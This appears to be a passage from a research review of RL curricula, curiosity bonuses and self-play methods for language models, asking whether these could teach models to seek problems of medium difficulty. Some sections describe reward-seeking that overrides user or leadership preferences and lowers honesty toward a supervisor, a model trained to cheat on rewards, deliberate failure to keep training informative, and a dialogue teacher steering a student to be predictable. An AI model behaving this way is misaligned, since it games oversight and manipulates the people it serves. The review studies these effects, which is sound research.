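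To seek learnability itself, a model also needs something inside it that tracks its own success rate. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on the internal activations of 60 models to predict how hard a problem is. The probes predicted human-labeled difficulty well, with a correlation of about 0.88 on one set of competition problems, but were much weaker at predicting difficulty as measured by models' performance. During GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the human-difficulty signal grew stronger and the performance signal got worse. If that holds for larger models, reinforcement learning strengthens the wrong signal for learnability-seeking, and a model could come to prefer problems that people find moderately hard rather than problems it solves half the time.

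It is even harder to infer that a model will seek learnable problems when the curriculum changes as the model learns. If practice made a model favour the kinds of problem it had trained on, it would already have mastered many of them and would have little left to learn from them. Practice also isn't a reliable guide to preference, since Wang and colleagues found that models prefer tasks whose ideal answers resemble what they write when free to write anything.

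### What a model has read about its training

Papers about curricula are public and end up in the training data of later models. A model could learn from them how developers train models like it, and act on what it infers the trainers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, come nearest to testing this. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented news articles and academic papers implying that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code, while another authority, such as the user or the company's leadership, prefers a different way. They trained the other copy on documents implying the reverse. The gap between the copies in how often they wrote the loop the first way measures how far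 the model follows the grader. This gap grew from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps stayed near zero when the documents contrasted other pairs of authorities. On a test in which finishing the task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, the choice of documents also affected the late checkpoint's honesty much more than the early one's.

So text about rewards can change what a model does, and more reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to such text. A control also supports the method, since a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its rewards showed a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

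The implication is the opposite for a learnability curriculum, because an accurate account of LILO describes graders that reward right answers. A model that chose problems to earn reward from such a grader would choose the one it always solves. It would seek learnable problems only if it had learned the looser account, common in writing about these methods, that good models push themselves at the edge of their ability. The same design could test this. One copy of the model would read that graders reward choosing problems it solves about half the time, and the other would read that they reward choosing problems it is sure to solve. Both would then choose from the menu of three problems.

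### Selection between whole runs

Developers usually train several versions and keep the best. This outer selection can reward behavior that no single update rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with very small learners. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. The agent trains only on the present reward, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now to improve their own future situation.

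The same pattern appeared in a simulated news recommender. Recommenders selected in this way were more accurate and shifted their users' interests further, although only the fairly accurate ones showed the extra shift. Q-learning, an ordinary algorithm, also failed the dilemma test in three of five runs without any selection between agents, because its current action was correlated with its previous one. Rotating the agents between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own investment, nearly restored the intended behaviour in the small tests but had little effect in the recommender.

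In a population of LILO runs, the analogous advantage would go to a policy that keeps its own curriculum informative. A policy with more varied attempts would have fewer questions stuck at zero or eight successes out of eight, so it would get more usable updates and might finish ahead. Failing on purpose would also keep questions useful for training, but it would lower the accuracy that developers select for. Neither trait is a tendency to pick middling problems, and developers can't rank runs on how they pick problems if the runs never involve picking. Selection between runs is also weak. Keeping the best of sixteen runs supplies at most four bits of information about which traits to favour, while the updates within each run draw on many thousands of marked answers. Krueger and colleagues' populations, by contrast, went through selection repeatedly.

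A later post by one of the same authors, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, proposes running the dilemma on language models. It reports no results and explains why they would be hard to interpret. The test was built to compare learning algorithms, so a trained model must first be given the goal, through a prompt or further training. A model that cooperates with its future self may also only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. A version for curricula would avoid part of this difficulty, since the reward already contains the goal. It would let a policy's failures determine its later questions, select between many such runs, and check whether the selected policies get questions wrong that they can solve.

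## Curiosity bonuses inside the reward

A curiosity bonus, unlike a curriculum, changes the reward for each answer, so every update pushes the model towards whatever the formula defines as curious. Published formulas differ a good deal in their definitions.

### Surprise and disagreement in CDE

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model settle early on a few ways of answering. *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration; Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar ones. One version of the bonus uses the probabilities of the model that writes the answers. The other uses the critic, PPO's second network, which estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to end up right.

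The model's own signal is the average surprise of the tokens it wrote:

B = −(1/T) · Σₜ log π(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model gave each token just before writing it. B is about 0.1 if that probability is typically about 90%, and about 0.5 if it is typically about 60%.

Dai and colleagues gave the critic between two and sixteen output heads, each making its own prediction. In the runs with eight or sixteen heads, each head trained on its own random half of the data. The bonus for a token grows with the heads' disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of their predictions at that point. The heads make similar predictions where the critic has seen many similar answers and differ more where it has seen few. Average disagreement fell steadily during training, and it was lower on the training problems than on contest problems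 and science questions from outside the training set. Disagreement therefore works as a rough substitute for counting past visits. Dai and colleagues had also tried counting directly, by sorting whole answers into cells by meaning, but most answers fell into the same few cells.

### What the cap does and doesn't prevent

In CDE, a right answer earns a task reward r of +1 and a wrong one −1. The surprise bonus comes on top, with a ceiling:

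total = r + ω · min( |r|/κ , α·B )

In their runs, Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1, and lower the weight ω during training. When ω is 1, the bonus equals B, capped at one third. The table gives a worked example with four answers to one problem, using GRPO as the training algorithm.

| Answer | B | Bonus | Total reward | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
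| Right, familiar | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | +1 | +0.88 |
| Right, unusual | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | +1 | +1.11 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −1 | −1.11 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −1 | −0.88 |

Because of the novelty bonus, the update strengthens the more unusual of the two right answers more, and weakens the confident mistake more than the hesitant one. Novelty can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, because a wrong answer's total reward is at most −0.67 and a right answer's is at least 1. The bonus also has a ceiling, so once the typical token probability drops below about 72%, a stranger answer earns nothing extra.

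The cap doesn't help when all the answers to a problem are right. Plain GRPO then gives every answer an advantage of zero. With a curiosity bonus, suppose three familiar right answers total 1.10 each and an unusual one totals 1.33. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small here, giving advantages of −0.58 for each familiar answer and +1.73 for the unusual one. Plain GRPO would give the same advantages to three wrong answers and one right one. So on a problem the model has mastered, the update discourages three right answers purely because they are familiar, and on a problem it gets entirely wrong, the update encourages the most unusual wrong answer. A learnability curriculum discards both kinds of problem.

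Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and tested it on four sets of competition mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 48.2% with plain GRPO to 50.6% with the surprise bonus, and from 46.5% with plain PPO to 48.6% with sixteen critic heads. With only two heads, accuracy was almost the same as with plain PPO. The models trained with a bonus improved more slowly at first but pulled ahead later.

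Early in plain GRPO training, the model's right answers were less surprising to it than its wrong ones. This gap closed as training went on, so the model's confidence no longer tracked whether it was right. The surprise bonus had the side effect of keeping the gap open. A bonus like this might therefore help a model keep its sense of its own success rate, which Lugoloobi and Russell saw weaken under GRPO. A model would need that sense to seek learnable problems, but the bonus would not make it prefer them.

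### Other ways to reward an unusual answer

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Navigate the Unknown*, avoid the distortion on problems where every answer is right by adding the bonus after computing the advantages. Their method, IMAGINE, measures novelty with two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its output on every answer the model writes. The copying error is large for unfamiliar answers and shrinks as similar ones recur. Only wrong answers earn the bonus, which directs exploration to problems the model still fails.

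IMAGINE does not cap its bonus relative to the task reward, so the bonus can reverse the direction of an update. In a group with one right answer and three wrong ones, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. A bonus of 1 raises that to +0.42, so the update makes the wrong answer more probable. The method still raised accuracy. On Countdown-4, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 38.7% with GRPO to 47.4%. On the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school math competition, it solved 11 of 30 problems instead of 9, the gain of about 22% that Gao and colleagues highlight. The model's answers during training were also longer and more varied.

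*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the model has been in a similar position before. Each time a position comes up, a separate network is trained to predict a fresh list of random coin flips, each +1 or −1. Since the flips are unpredictable, the network's best output is the average of the lists it has seen for that position. Each entry in that average is +1 or −1 after one visit and close to zero after many. Its expected square is 1/n after n visits, so a large output marks a rare position.

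The rare positions included unusual lines of reasoning, but also specialised terms and unnecessary Python code. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude code from the bonus in mathematics tasks and ignore isolated spikes. They also limit how much the bonus can change an answer's advantage to a fixed fraction of the advantage's size. Average accuracy on six mathematics sets rose from 40.5% with GRPO to 42.2% with the bonus, and accuracy on a set of database queries from outside the training data rose from 74.7% to 78.0%. Answers became shorter and more focused, whereas IMAGINE made them longer, so two novelty bonuses can lead to different habits.

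Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give a bonus only to right answers that differ in meaning from recent right answers to the same problem. They too add the bonus after GRPO's normalisation. The bonus raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics sets from 47.1% to 51.1%. The full method, which also restarts problems the model never solves from the partial solution it wrote with the least uncertainty, reached 52.0%. When they made the bonus five times larger, accuracy fell to 41.6%.

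The four formulas differ sharply in which answers can earn anything, depending on how often the model solves the problem.

| Bonus | Model always fails | Model succeeds half the time | Model always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE (surprise) | All answers | All answers | All answers |
| IMAGINE | All answers | Wrong answers | None |
| *Count Counts* | None | All answers | None |
| ExTra | None | Right answers | All answers |

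The bonus in *Count Counts* follows a pattern that looks like learnability, because it is capped at a fraction of the advantage, which under GRPO is largest on average at a 50% success rate. But the training program still picks the problems. The bonus could teach the model to pick problems of medium difficulty only if designers let the model choose and credited each choice with the bonus that followed.

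### A bonus for finding out about the user

All four of these bonuses reward unusual answers. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) instead rewards a model for learning something. The model plays a teacher, and another language model plays a student with a hidden preference for either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, a classifier estimates the probability of each preference from the conversation. The teacher's bonus is the increase in the probability of the student's true preference.

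Suppose the classifier's output starts at 0.5 and the teacher asks how the student likes to learn. If the reply moves the output to 0.9, the bonus for the question is 0.4. A plainly worded question gets the same bonus as an eccentric one if the reply is the same. Asking again adds almost no bonus, because little uncertainty remains.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the classifier's accuracy at every turn instead of its increase. If accuracy is 0.9, which is 0.4 above chance, on each of ten turns, the teacher receives a total reward of 4.0 instead of 0.4. Teachers trained this way learned to prolong the conversation, and its quality suffered.

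Another variant rewarded the classifier's certainty, whether or not the classifier was right. In one example, the teacher continued with hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and explain it as the teacher trying to convince the classifier that the student belongs to one type. They also blame the ordinary reward, which ignored the student's preference. A model that learns to reduce uncertainty without a check against the truth may do so by making people easier to predict.

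The teacher trained with the bonus for increased accuracy learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn. A stronger language model judged its conversations better personalised than the baseline's in 75% of comparisons, but preferred their general quality in only 40%. A teacher trained with a bonus based on the logarithm of the probability won 74% of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5% on quality. The students were simulated and had only two possible preferences, so it is unclear how well asking about preferences would serve real users.

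### When a bonus changes the best behaviour

An extra reward can change which behaviour is best, and the effect can be unlimited when the model takes many steps. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and doing this forever earns more than reaching the goal. In earlier research, a simulated bicycle similarly rode in circles around its starting point.

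The remedy is to take away 3 points for every step back. Each position then has a value, its potential Φ, and the bonus for moving from position s to position s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole journey with no discount, the intermediate values cancel and the bonuses add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every route ends at the same potential, every route from a given start receives the same total bonus, and the best route stays the best. This is the exception that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. They also proved that no other form of bonus that depends on these steps is safe in general. Without further assumptions about the task, any other form may change which policy is best.

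The novelty bonuses fall outside the exception because they reward some complete answers more than others. A potential-based bonus whose potential ended at the same value for every answer would add the same total to each, so it could not favour an unusual right answer over a familiar one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, also classifies novelty and curiosity bonuses as able to change the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a method for converting any bonus into a form that leaves the best policies unchanged.

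Wan and colleagues cite an extension of the 1999 result to argue that their bonus for increased accuracy doesn't change the best policy. However, the potential at the end of a conversation depends on what the teacher has found out. Wan and colleagues multiply the bonus by 9, so a conversation that ends with the classifier at 0.95 receives 4.05 points in total, while one that ends at 0.5 receives none. For the exception to apply, the program would have to cancel this difference at the last turn, but their formulas don't do this. The bonus therefore rewards knowing the student's preference even when that knowledge doesn't improve the lesson.

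Even a bonus that fits the exception could have a lasting effect on a language model. Real training stops short of the best possible policy, so two runs with the same best policy can produce different models if a bonus led one of them to practise different things.

### When the bonus fades or stops

Dai and colleagues compared four schedules for the weight ω. With a constant weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, no better than with no bonus. Reducing the weight linearly gave 48.7%, and reducing it along a cosine curve gave 49.7%. Keeping the bonus strong at first and then removing it abruptly gave the best result, 50.6%. The critic's bonus needed no schedule, because disagreement between the heads shrinks with experience. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain fade similarly.

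Removing the bonus does not undo what the model has learned from it. Later updates depend only on the task reward, so they directly discourage a curious habit only if it lowers that reward. A habit of asking pointless questions in a timed task would probably disappear. Solving problems in several ways doesn't lower the reward when all of them work, although plain reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's answers anyway. After Dai and colleagues abruptly removed the bonus, their model was still more likely than the plain GRPO model to get at least one of sixteen attempts right on the 2024 AIME. This is consistent with lasting variety, but higher accuracy on each attempt could also explain it.

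A bonus that fades with familiarity favours a general habit of moving on to unfamiliar answers, because a model that repeats one formerly unusual answer soon stops earning it. But the model would need some way to tell what is unfamiliar. IMAGINE and *Count Counts* track familiarity in separate networks whose output the model never reads. In CDE, the model can earn the bonus by writing less predictably. The dialogue teacher can tell what is unfamiliar most easily, since each student is new and the conversation shows whether the student has stated a preference. Asking about preferences early therefore keeps earning the bonus throughout training, and this seems the most likely of these habits to become general.

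### What the finished model could inherit

A finished model no longer receives a bonus, so it can keep only the behaviour that the bonus strengthened. The clearest evidence of this comes from Hu and colleagues, who compared the answers of their finished models on the six test sets. An index of word overlap between answers to the same problem fell from 82.8 to 80.6, and a measure of how much the answers varied in meaning rose from 4.29 to 4.98. The change is modest, and restarting from partial solutions may have contributed to it, because the measurement covers the full method.

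Whether such habits spread from answering problems to choosing them is conjecture. If they did, as selfishness did in Jiao and colleagues' game-playing model, each bonus would have a different effect on a model offered an easy, a medium and a hopeless problem. CDE's surprise bonus could make the model's choices less predictable and spread them more evenly over the three problems. ExTra's bonus could lead the model to solve whichever problem it picked in varied ways. The dialogue bonus could lead it to ask which problem the user most needs solved.

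Training with IMAGINE or *Count Counts* might leave a model with a broader preference for novelty, and such a model would favour the least familiar problem. Unfamiliar problems are often harder, so it might pick the medium-difficulty problem and appear to seek learnability. But it would stop picking a problem it had seen many times, even if it still failed half of its attempts, whereas a model that seeks learnability would keep picking it.

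None of these bonuses rewards a model for choosing problems of medium difficulty. The main experiments in all five papers measure answers or conversations, and none lets the trained model choose its problems. The dialogue work comes closest, since the teacher chooses what to ask. The teacher's ordinary reward ignored the student's preference, so without the bonus the teacher had little to gain by asking. When success at a task depends on finding something out, a model can learn to gather information with only the task reward.

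## PAPRIKA: training a model to gather information

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang et al., 2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on games it can rarely win without first gathering information. On each turn the model writes a question or a move, and a program or a second language model replies, until the model wins or runs out of turns. The training method, PAPRIKA, includes no reward for novelty or information.

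The games come in ten groups. In twenty questions, the model identifies a secret topic by asking yes-or-no questions. "Guess my city" also allows open questions. In Wordle and Mastermind, the model guesses a hidden word or a four-digit code and is told how close each guess came. The model also plays a customer-service agent who must work out, for instance, why a refrigerator keeps beeping, and, in another game, a detective. In Battleship and Minesweeper, ships or mines are hidden on a grid. In a puzzle about cellular automata, the model must find the rule that turns one row of zeros and ones into the next. In the last group, a bandit game, the model has 20 presses to find out which of several buttons pays out most often.

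### One game of twenty questions

In one game the secret topic was the orca. The trained model first asked whether the animal was a mammal (yes), whether it lived mainly on land (no) and whether it lived in saltwater (yes). Those three answers left little except whales, dolphins and seals. Questions about diet and fins added almost no information. The model then wasted a turn asking whether the animal was a shark, since sharks aren't mammals. After learning that the animal had a dorsal fin and was longer than six feet, it guessed the orca on its ninth turn.

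The untrained model first asked about legs and flight, and did not establish that the animal was a mammal until its seventh question. It then asked whether the animal gave birth to live young, which nearly all mammals do, and on its ninth turn whether it was a human. It failed to identify the animal within twenty turns on all four attempts. It was also unlucky, because the language model answering its questions wrongly confirmed that orcas have gills.

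The expected information from a yes-or-no question, in bits, is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p)

where p is the probability that the answer is yes. It reaches one bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the answer is certain, as it was for the shark question. Twenty one-bit answers can tell about a million topics apart.

The curve peaks in the same place as learnability, but here p is the chance of a "yes", not the chance that the model succeeds. A model that learned a general rule, such as "pick whatever has the least predictable outcome", might apply it when offered easy, medium and hopeless problems, and choose the medium one. This is conjecture, because Tajwar and colleagues never offer the model that choice.

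### How the games become training data

For each training task, the untrained model plays 20 games (100 for Mastermind), with a setting that makes its choices more random so that its strategies vary. The preferred game is the one it wins in the fewest turns. The program pairs it with a randomly chosen game that the model lost or took many more turns to win. Training starts with ordinary imitation of 17,181 winning games. It then uses 5,260 pairs to raise

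log σ( β · [D(preferred) − D(other)] )

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and D adds up, over the model's own moves in a game, the logarithm of how much more probable the current model makes each move than the starting model did. An imitation term stays in the objective, because this comparison alone can make even the preferred games less probable.

Training compares whole games, so it would reinforce the shark question as much as the mammal question if both appeared in the preferred game. It favors better questions only because they appear more often in quick wins. A topic the model never guesses drops out of training, as it would under LILO, because there is no winning game to prefer. The model won at least one game for 84% of the topics in twenty questions but only 39% of the Mastermind codes.

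### Why asking pays

Suppose there are eight equally likely topics and four turns. A model that asks three questions, each halving the list, and then names the remaining topic always wins, while one that guesses a new topic every turn wins half the time. A model with only one turn can't win by asking, and wins one game in eight by guessing. Questions help only because the model can use the answers later, so rewarding wins is enough to teach it to ask.

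The same reward also teaches the model to stop asking questions once the topic is clear, because further questions lengthen the game and make it less likely to be the preferred one. The dialogue teacher's curiosity bonus, by contrast, rewarded knowing a student's preference whether or not the lesson improved. Tajwar and colleagues themselves contrast their approach with intrinsic motivation. They want the model to gather only the information a task requires. Stopping early is not possible in the bandit game, where the model must use all 20 presses.

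Other methods link information to success more explicitly. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026), a survey of how training shapes models' use of search, describes CoBRA, which compares results with and without a search tool to teach a model when searching is worthwhile. Another method, StepSearch, rewards the information gained at each search and penalises redundant searches, which is closer to a curiosity bonus.

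### Task groups left out of training

After Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on all ten groups, its average success rate rose by 47% of its original value. The model also needed fewer turns in every group where the number of turns can vary. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed.

They then trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. After training without any bandit games, it identified the best button in 62.25% of games, compared with 42.25% before. Guessing at random among the five buttons would be right 20% of the time. Training also helped on the other left-out groups they report, though barely on Mastermind. However, in a standard version of the bandit game, which counts the reward from every press, the trained model did better with few buttons, but its lead disappeared as the number grew.

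This is good evidence that a trained way of behaving carries over to new situations. No experiment on LILO or the curiosity bonuses tested this as directly. But some of the improvement may have little to do with gathering information. In the six groups where a program checks the model's moves, a badly formatted answer counts as a loss, and these groups use much the same answer format. Practice on the other five could therefore raise the success rate on bandit games by preventing formatting errors, even if the model chose buttons no better.

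Tajwar and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4, and it got worse at all the games. Practice at long conversations therefore doesn't seem to explain the gains, although they suggest this copy may have broken down in training.

The tests measure the model's ability to gather information when it has a reason to. The prompt for twenty questions asks the model to find the topic in as few questions as possible. The bandit prompt asks it to collect information about the buttons, and the detective prompt asks it to "try to be information seeking". In every task group, including those left out of training, the score depends on what the model finds out. Tajwar and colleagues did not test whether the model tends to gather information when nothing depends on it. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) describes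 one possible measure, in which annotators record whether a model responds with a genuine question to a plain statement, such as one about football in Brazil.

### The curriculum

PAPRIKA also has a curriculum, but it played no part in the results above. Its selector scores a task by the standard deviation of the reward divided by the average reward. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, this comes to

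√((1−p)/p)

where p is now the success rate. The score is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 3 at 10%, so it favours tasks the model almost never solves. In the experiment, however, Tajwar and colleagues replaced the reward with the number of turns and counted a loss as 20. For a topic that the model either guesses in 8 turns or misses, the score then peaks at a success rate of about 71%. Neither version peaks at one half, as learnability does.

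The selector chooses among groups of topics rather than scoring every topic. It ranks each group by its average score so far plus an exploration bonus, which is larger for groups it has rarely tried. The language model never receives this bonus.

Tajwar and colleagues tested the curriculum only on the game twenty questions, with topics that another model had sorted into easy, medium and hard. After three rounds of 250 topics each, the success rate was 1.4% higher than with randomly chosen topics, and the rate of winning at least one of four games was 3.3% higher. They measured success rates overall and by difficulty, but not whether the curriculum changed the questions the model asked or the topics it would choose for itself, so the experiment is evidence only about training efficiency.

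### Models that explore too little

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, used three tasks to test how well models explore without special training for it. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family a fixed number of queries and scored the best result each model found. All three tasks contain traps that reward early commitment.

- In HillSearch, the model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve there. Seven hills reach a height of 5 at most. An eighth reaches 20, but it drops to half that height within about 0.08 of its peak.
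- In TreeSearch, the model uncovers rewards in a branching tree, one neighbouring node at a time. On three of the six main branches the rewards rise quickly and then almost stop. On the other three they start lower and keep rising.
- In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions hold. Eighty of them are copies of one condition on four switches, which a random setting satisfies one time in 16. The other conditions give no clue to it.

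For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a simple program for each task. The HillSearch program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point so far. The MaxSatSearch program spends half its queries on random settings, then flips single switches. With 48 queries, the random half hits the repeated condition about 79% of the time. The scores below are shares of the best possible result. In each cell, the first number is for one run of 48 queries and the second is for the best of four separate runs of 12.

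| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, more reasoning | 0.58 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Simple program, one run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

JafariRaviz and colleagues looked most closely at the runs of Qwen2.5-7B, which queried around the first decent hill, followed whichever branch it entered to the end, and changed only a few switches at a time. Larger budgets helped the models in their tests much less than the simple programs did. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in models that work with images. All of them improved with more interactions, but by less and less, and the stronger ones levelled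 off later.

Splitting the query budget into separate runs helps these models because each new run starts without the previous run's early find, so the model can't stick to it. Splitting can't help an ideal explorer, which could make all the same queries in a single run. In TreeSearch, runs of 12 also help because 12 queries are exactly enough to reach the end of a good branch. With 36 queries in total, three runs of 12 still did much better than one long run, but four runs of 9 were mostly no better than the long run.

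Replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals also helped. Qwen2.5-7B's score on HillSearch rose from 0.33 to 0.62 with six summaries. The summaries listed the unexplored gaps and prompted the model to consider whether it was stuck, so they also reminded it to explore.

The models stopped exploring early, even though the prompts asked for the highest value and exploring more would have helped them find it. A strong general curiosity should have kept them looking, so these results count against the idea that ordinary training had given these particular models such curiosity. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

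### What ordinary training does to exploration

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models explore three simulated text worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured the share of places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Reinforcement learning on tasks alone lowered this share from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one bedroom scene, a model trained only on tasks output that it was done at the first step. A model also trained with a reward for coverage explored the same room for 49 steps and discovered 87% of what it contained.

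Task rewards improved information-gathering in PAPRIKA but reduced exploration here. This is probably because each PAPRIKA game has a new secret, while a model can learn where mugs usually are in a simulated household and stop looking. When Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed how objects worked or added distracting ones, the model trained only on tasks succeeded much less often.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) encouraged exploration by giving the model up to three attempts at the same task and multiplying the reward by 0.6 for each additional attempt. Suppose the attempts stop at the first success, rushing wins 30% of attempts, and exploring always loses the first attempt but guarantees the second. With one attempt, rushing earns an average reward of 0.3 and exploring earns nothing. With up to three, rushing earns about 0.48 and exploring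 earns 0.6.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 to 19 percentage points on two puzzle games and a simulated online shop. It also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. Jiang and colleagues criticise PAPRIKA for learning from recorded games, which they say limits the model to imitation.

Some larger models explore well when asked. In Ye and colleagues' test, where the prompt told models to be curious, GPT-4.1 found 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%. *AllocBench* (2026) suggests that models may not explore unasked. It gave four frontier models a limited budget to spend on kinds of item that might not recur. In an abstract game, each model waited more than 70% of the time for evidence that a kind recurred. When the choice was which reusable scripts to write, a setting closer to real work, none waited more than 12%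 of the time, even though they had the same information.

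## Absolute Zero and R-Zero: rewarding the choice of problem

In PAPRIKA, the model chose the questions but not the secret topics. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a language model writes the training problems. Unlike a model trained with LILO, it earns a reward that depends on how hard the problems are for a solver. What a finished model could inherit from these systems depends on whether developers keep the model that writes the problems.

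### One model in both roles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to write programming puzzles and to solve them. A puzzle consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. The solver has to work out a missing part by predicting the output, finding an input that leads to a known output, or writing the program from examples.

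To get a new program, the training code shows the model six earlier puzzles and asks for one that differs from them and demands "deep algorithmic reasoning". Python runs the proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives two different outputs. The model then attempts the puzzle eight times. The share of right answers, p, sets the reward for having written it:

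reward for writing = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 if p = 0 or p = 1

As a solver, the same model earns 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format. Leaving aside clipping, the update adds up two kinds of term:

A_write · ∇ log π(puzzle | request) + A_solve · ∇ log π(answer | puzzle)

A_write and A_solve are the advantages for writing and solving puzzles, and the training code normalises them separately. The writing term raises or lowers the probability that the model produces a particular puzzle, and LILO's update has only the solving term. Both terms change the same parameters. An answer gets no credit for the reward that its puzzle earned, so the model has no direct incentive to fail on purpose to make its puzzles look harder.

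### Two models in R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. No program checks the answers. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and the training code treats the most common answer as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

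1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for resembling other problems in the same batch. After five updates, the Challenger's weights stay fixed while it writes 8,000 problems. The training code keeps those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on them for fifteen updates, earning 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 otherwise, and the cycle starts again.

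### What each reward favours

| Success rate | Absolute Zero's reward for writing | R-Zero's reward for writing | Learnability, p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward peaks at one half, as learnability does. Absolute Zero's reward is highest when the model solves a puzzle exactly once, which gives a reward of 0.875 with eight attempts. Zhao and colleagues describe the best-rewarded tasks as moderately difficult and call the reward a measure of learnability, but it matches neither p(1−p) nor learning progress.

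In practice the favoured puzzles are somewhat easier than the formula suggests, because eight attempts often miss a rare success. A puzzle with a true success rate of p fails all eight attempts with probability (1−p)⁸ and then earns nothing. Its average reward is therefore

(1−p) − (1−p)⁸

Absolute Zero's average reward for a puzzle is highest, at 0.65, when the model solves the puzzle about 26% of the time. For a puzzle that the model solves one time in twenty, the average reward is only 0.29.

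R-Zero's p̂ measures how much the Solver's answers agree, not whether they are right. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, p̂ is 1 and the Challenger gets no reward, although the Solver has a lot to learn from the problem. If all ten answers differ, p̂ is 0.1, its lowest possible value, and the reward is 0.2. An ambiguous problem that splits the answers evenly between two readings gets the full reward of 1.

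The coin-flip problem recurs in Absolute Zero. The method excludes programs with random output by running each program twice. But if a program returns true or false and the model can't follow it, guessing succeeds about half the time, so the puzzle still gets a reward of about 0.5.

Huang and colleagues checked the Solver's majority answers against GPT-4o's. The majority was right on 79% of the training problems in the first round and 63% in the third. Over the same rounds, the accuracy of a fixed copy of the Solver fell from 59% to 47%, so the problems got harder. But a growing share of the Solver's rewards went to wrong answers.

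### Which weights the reward trains

In Absolute Zero, a single model practises both roles, writer and solver, so the finished model has been rewarded for writing problems. Zhao and colleagues' collection *Absolute Zero Reasoner* (andrewzh, 2025), on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, holds five such models, with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters.

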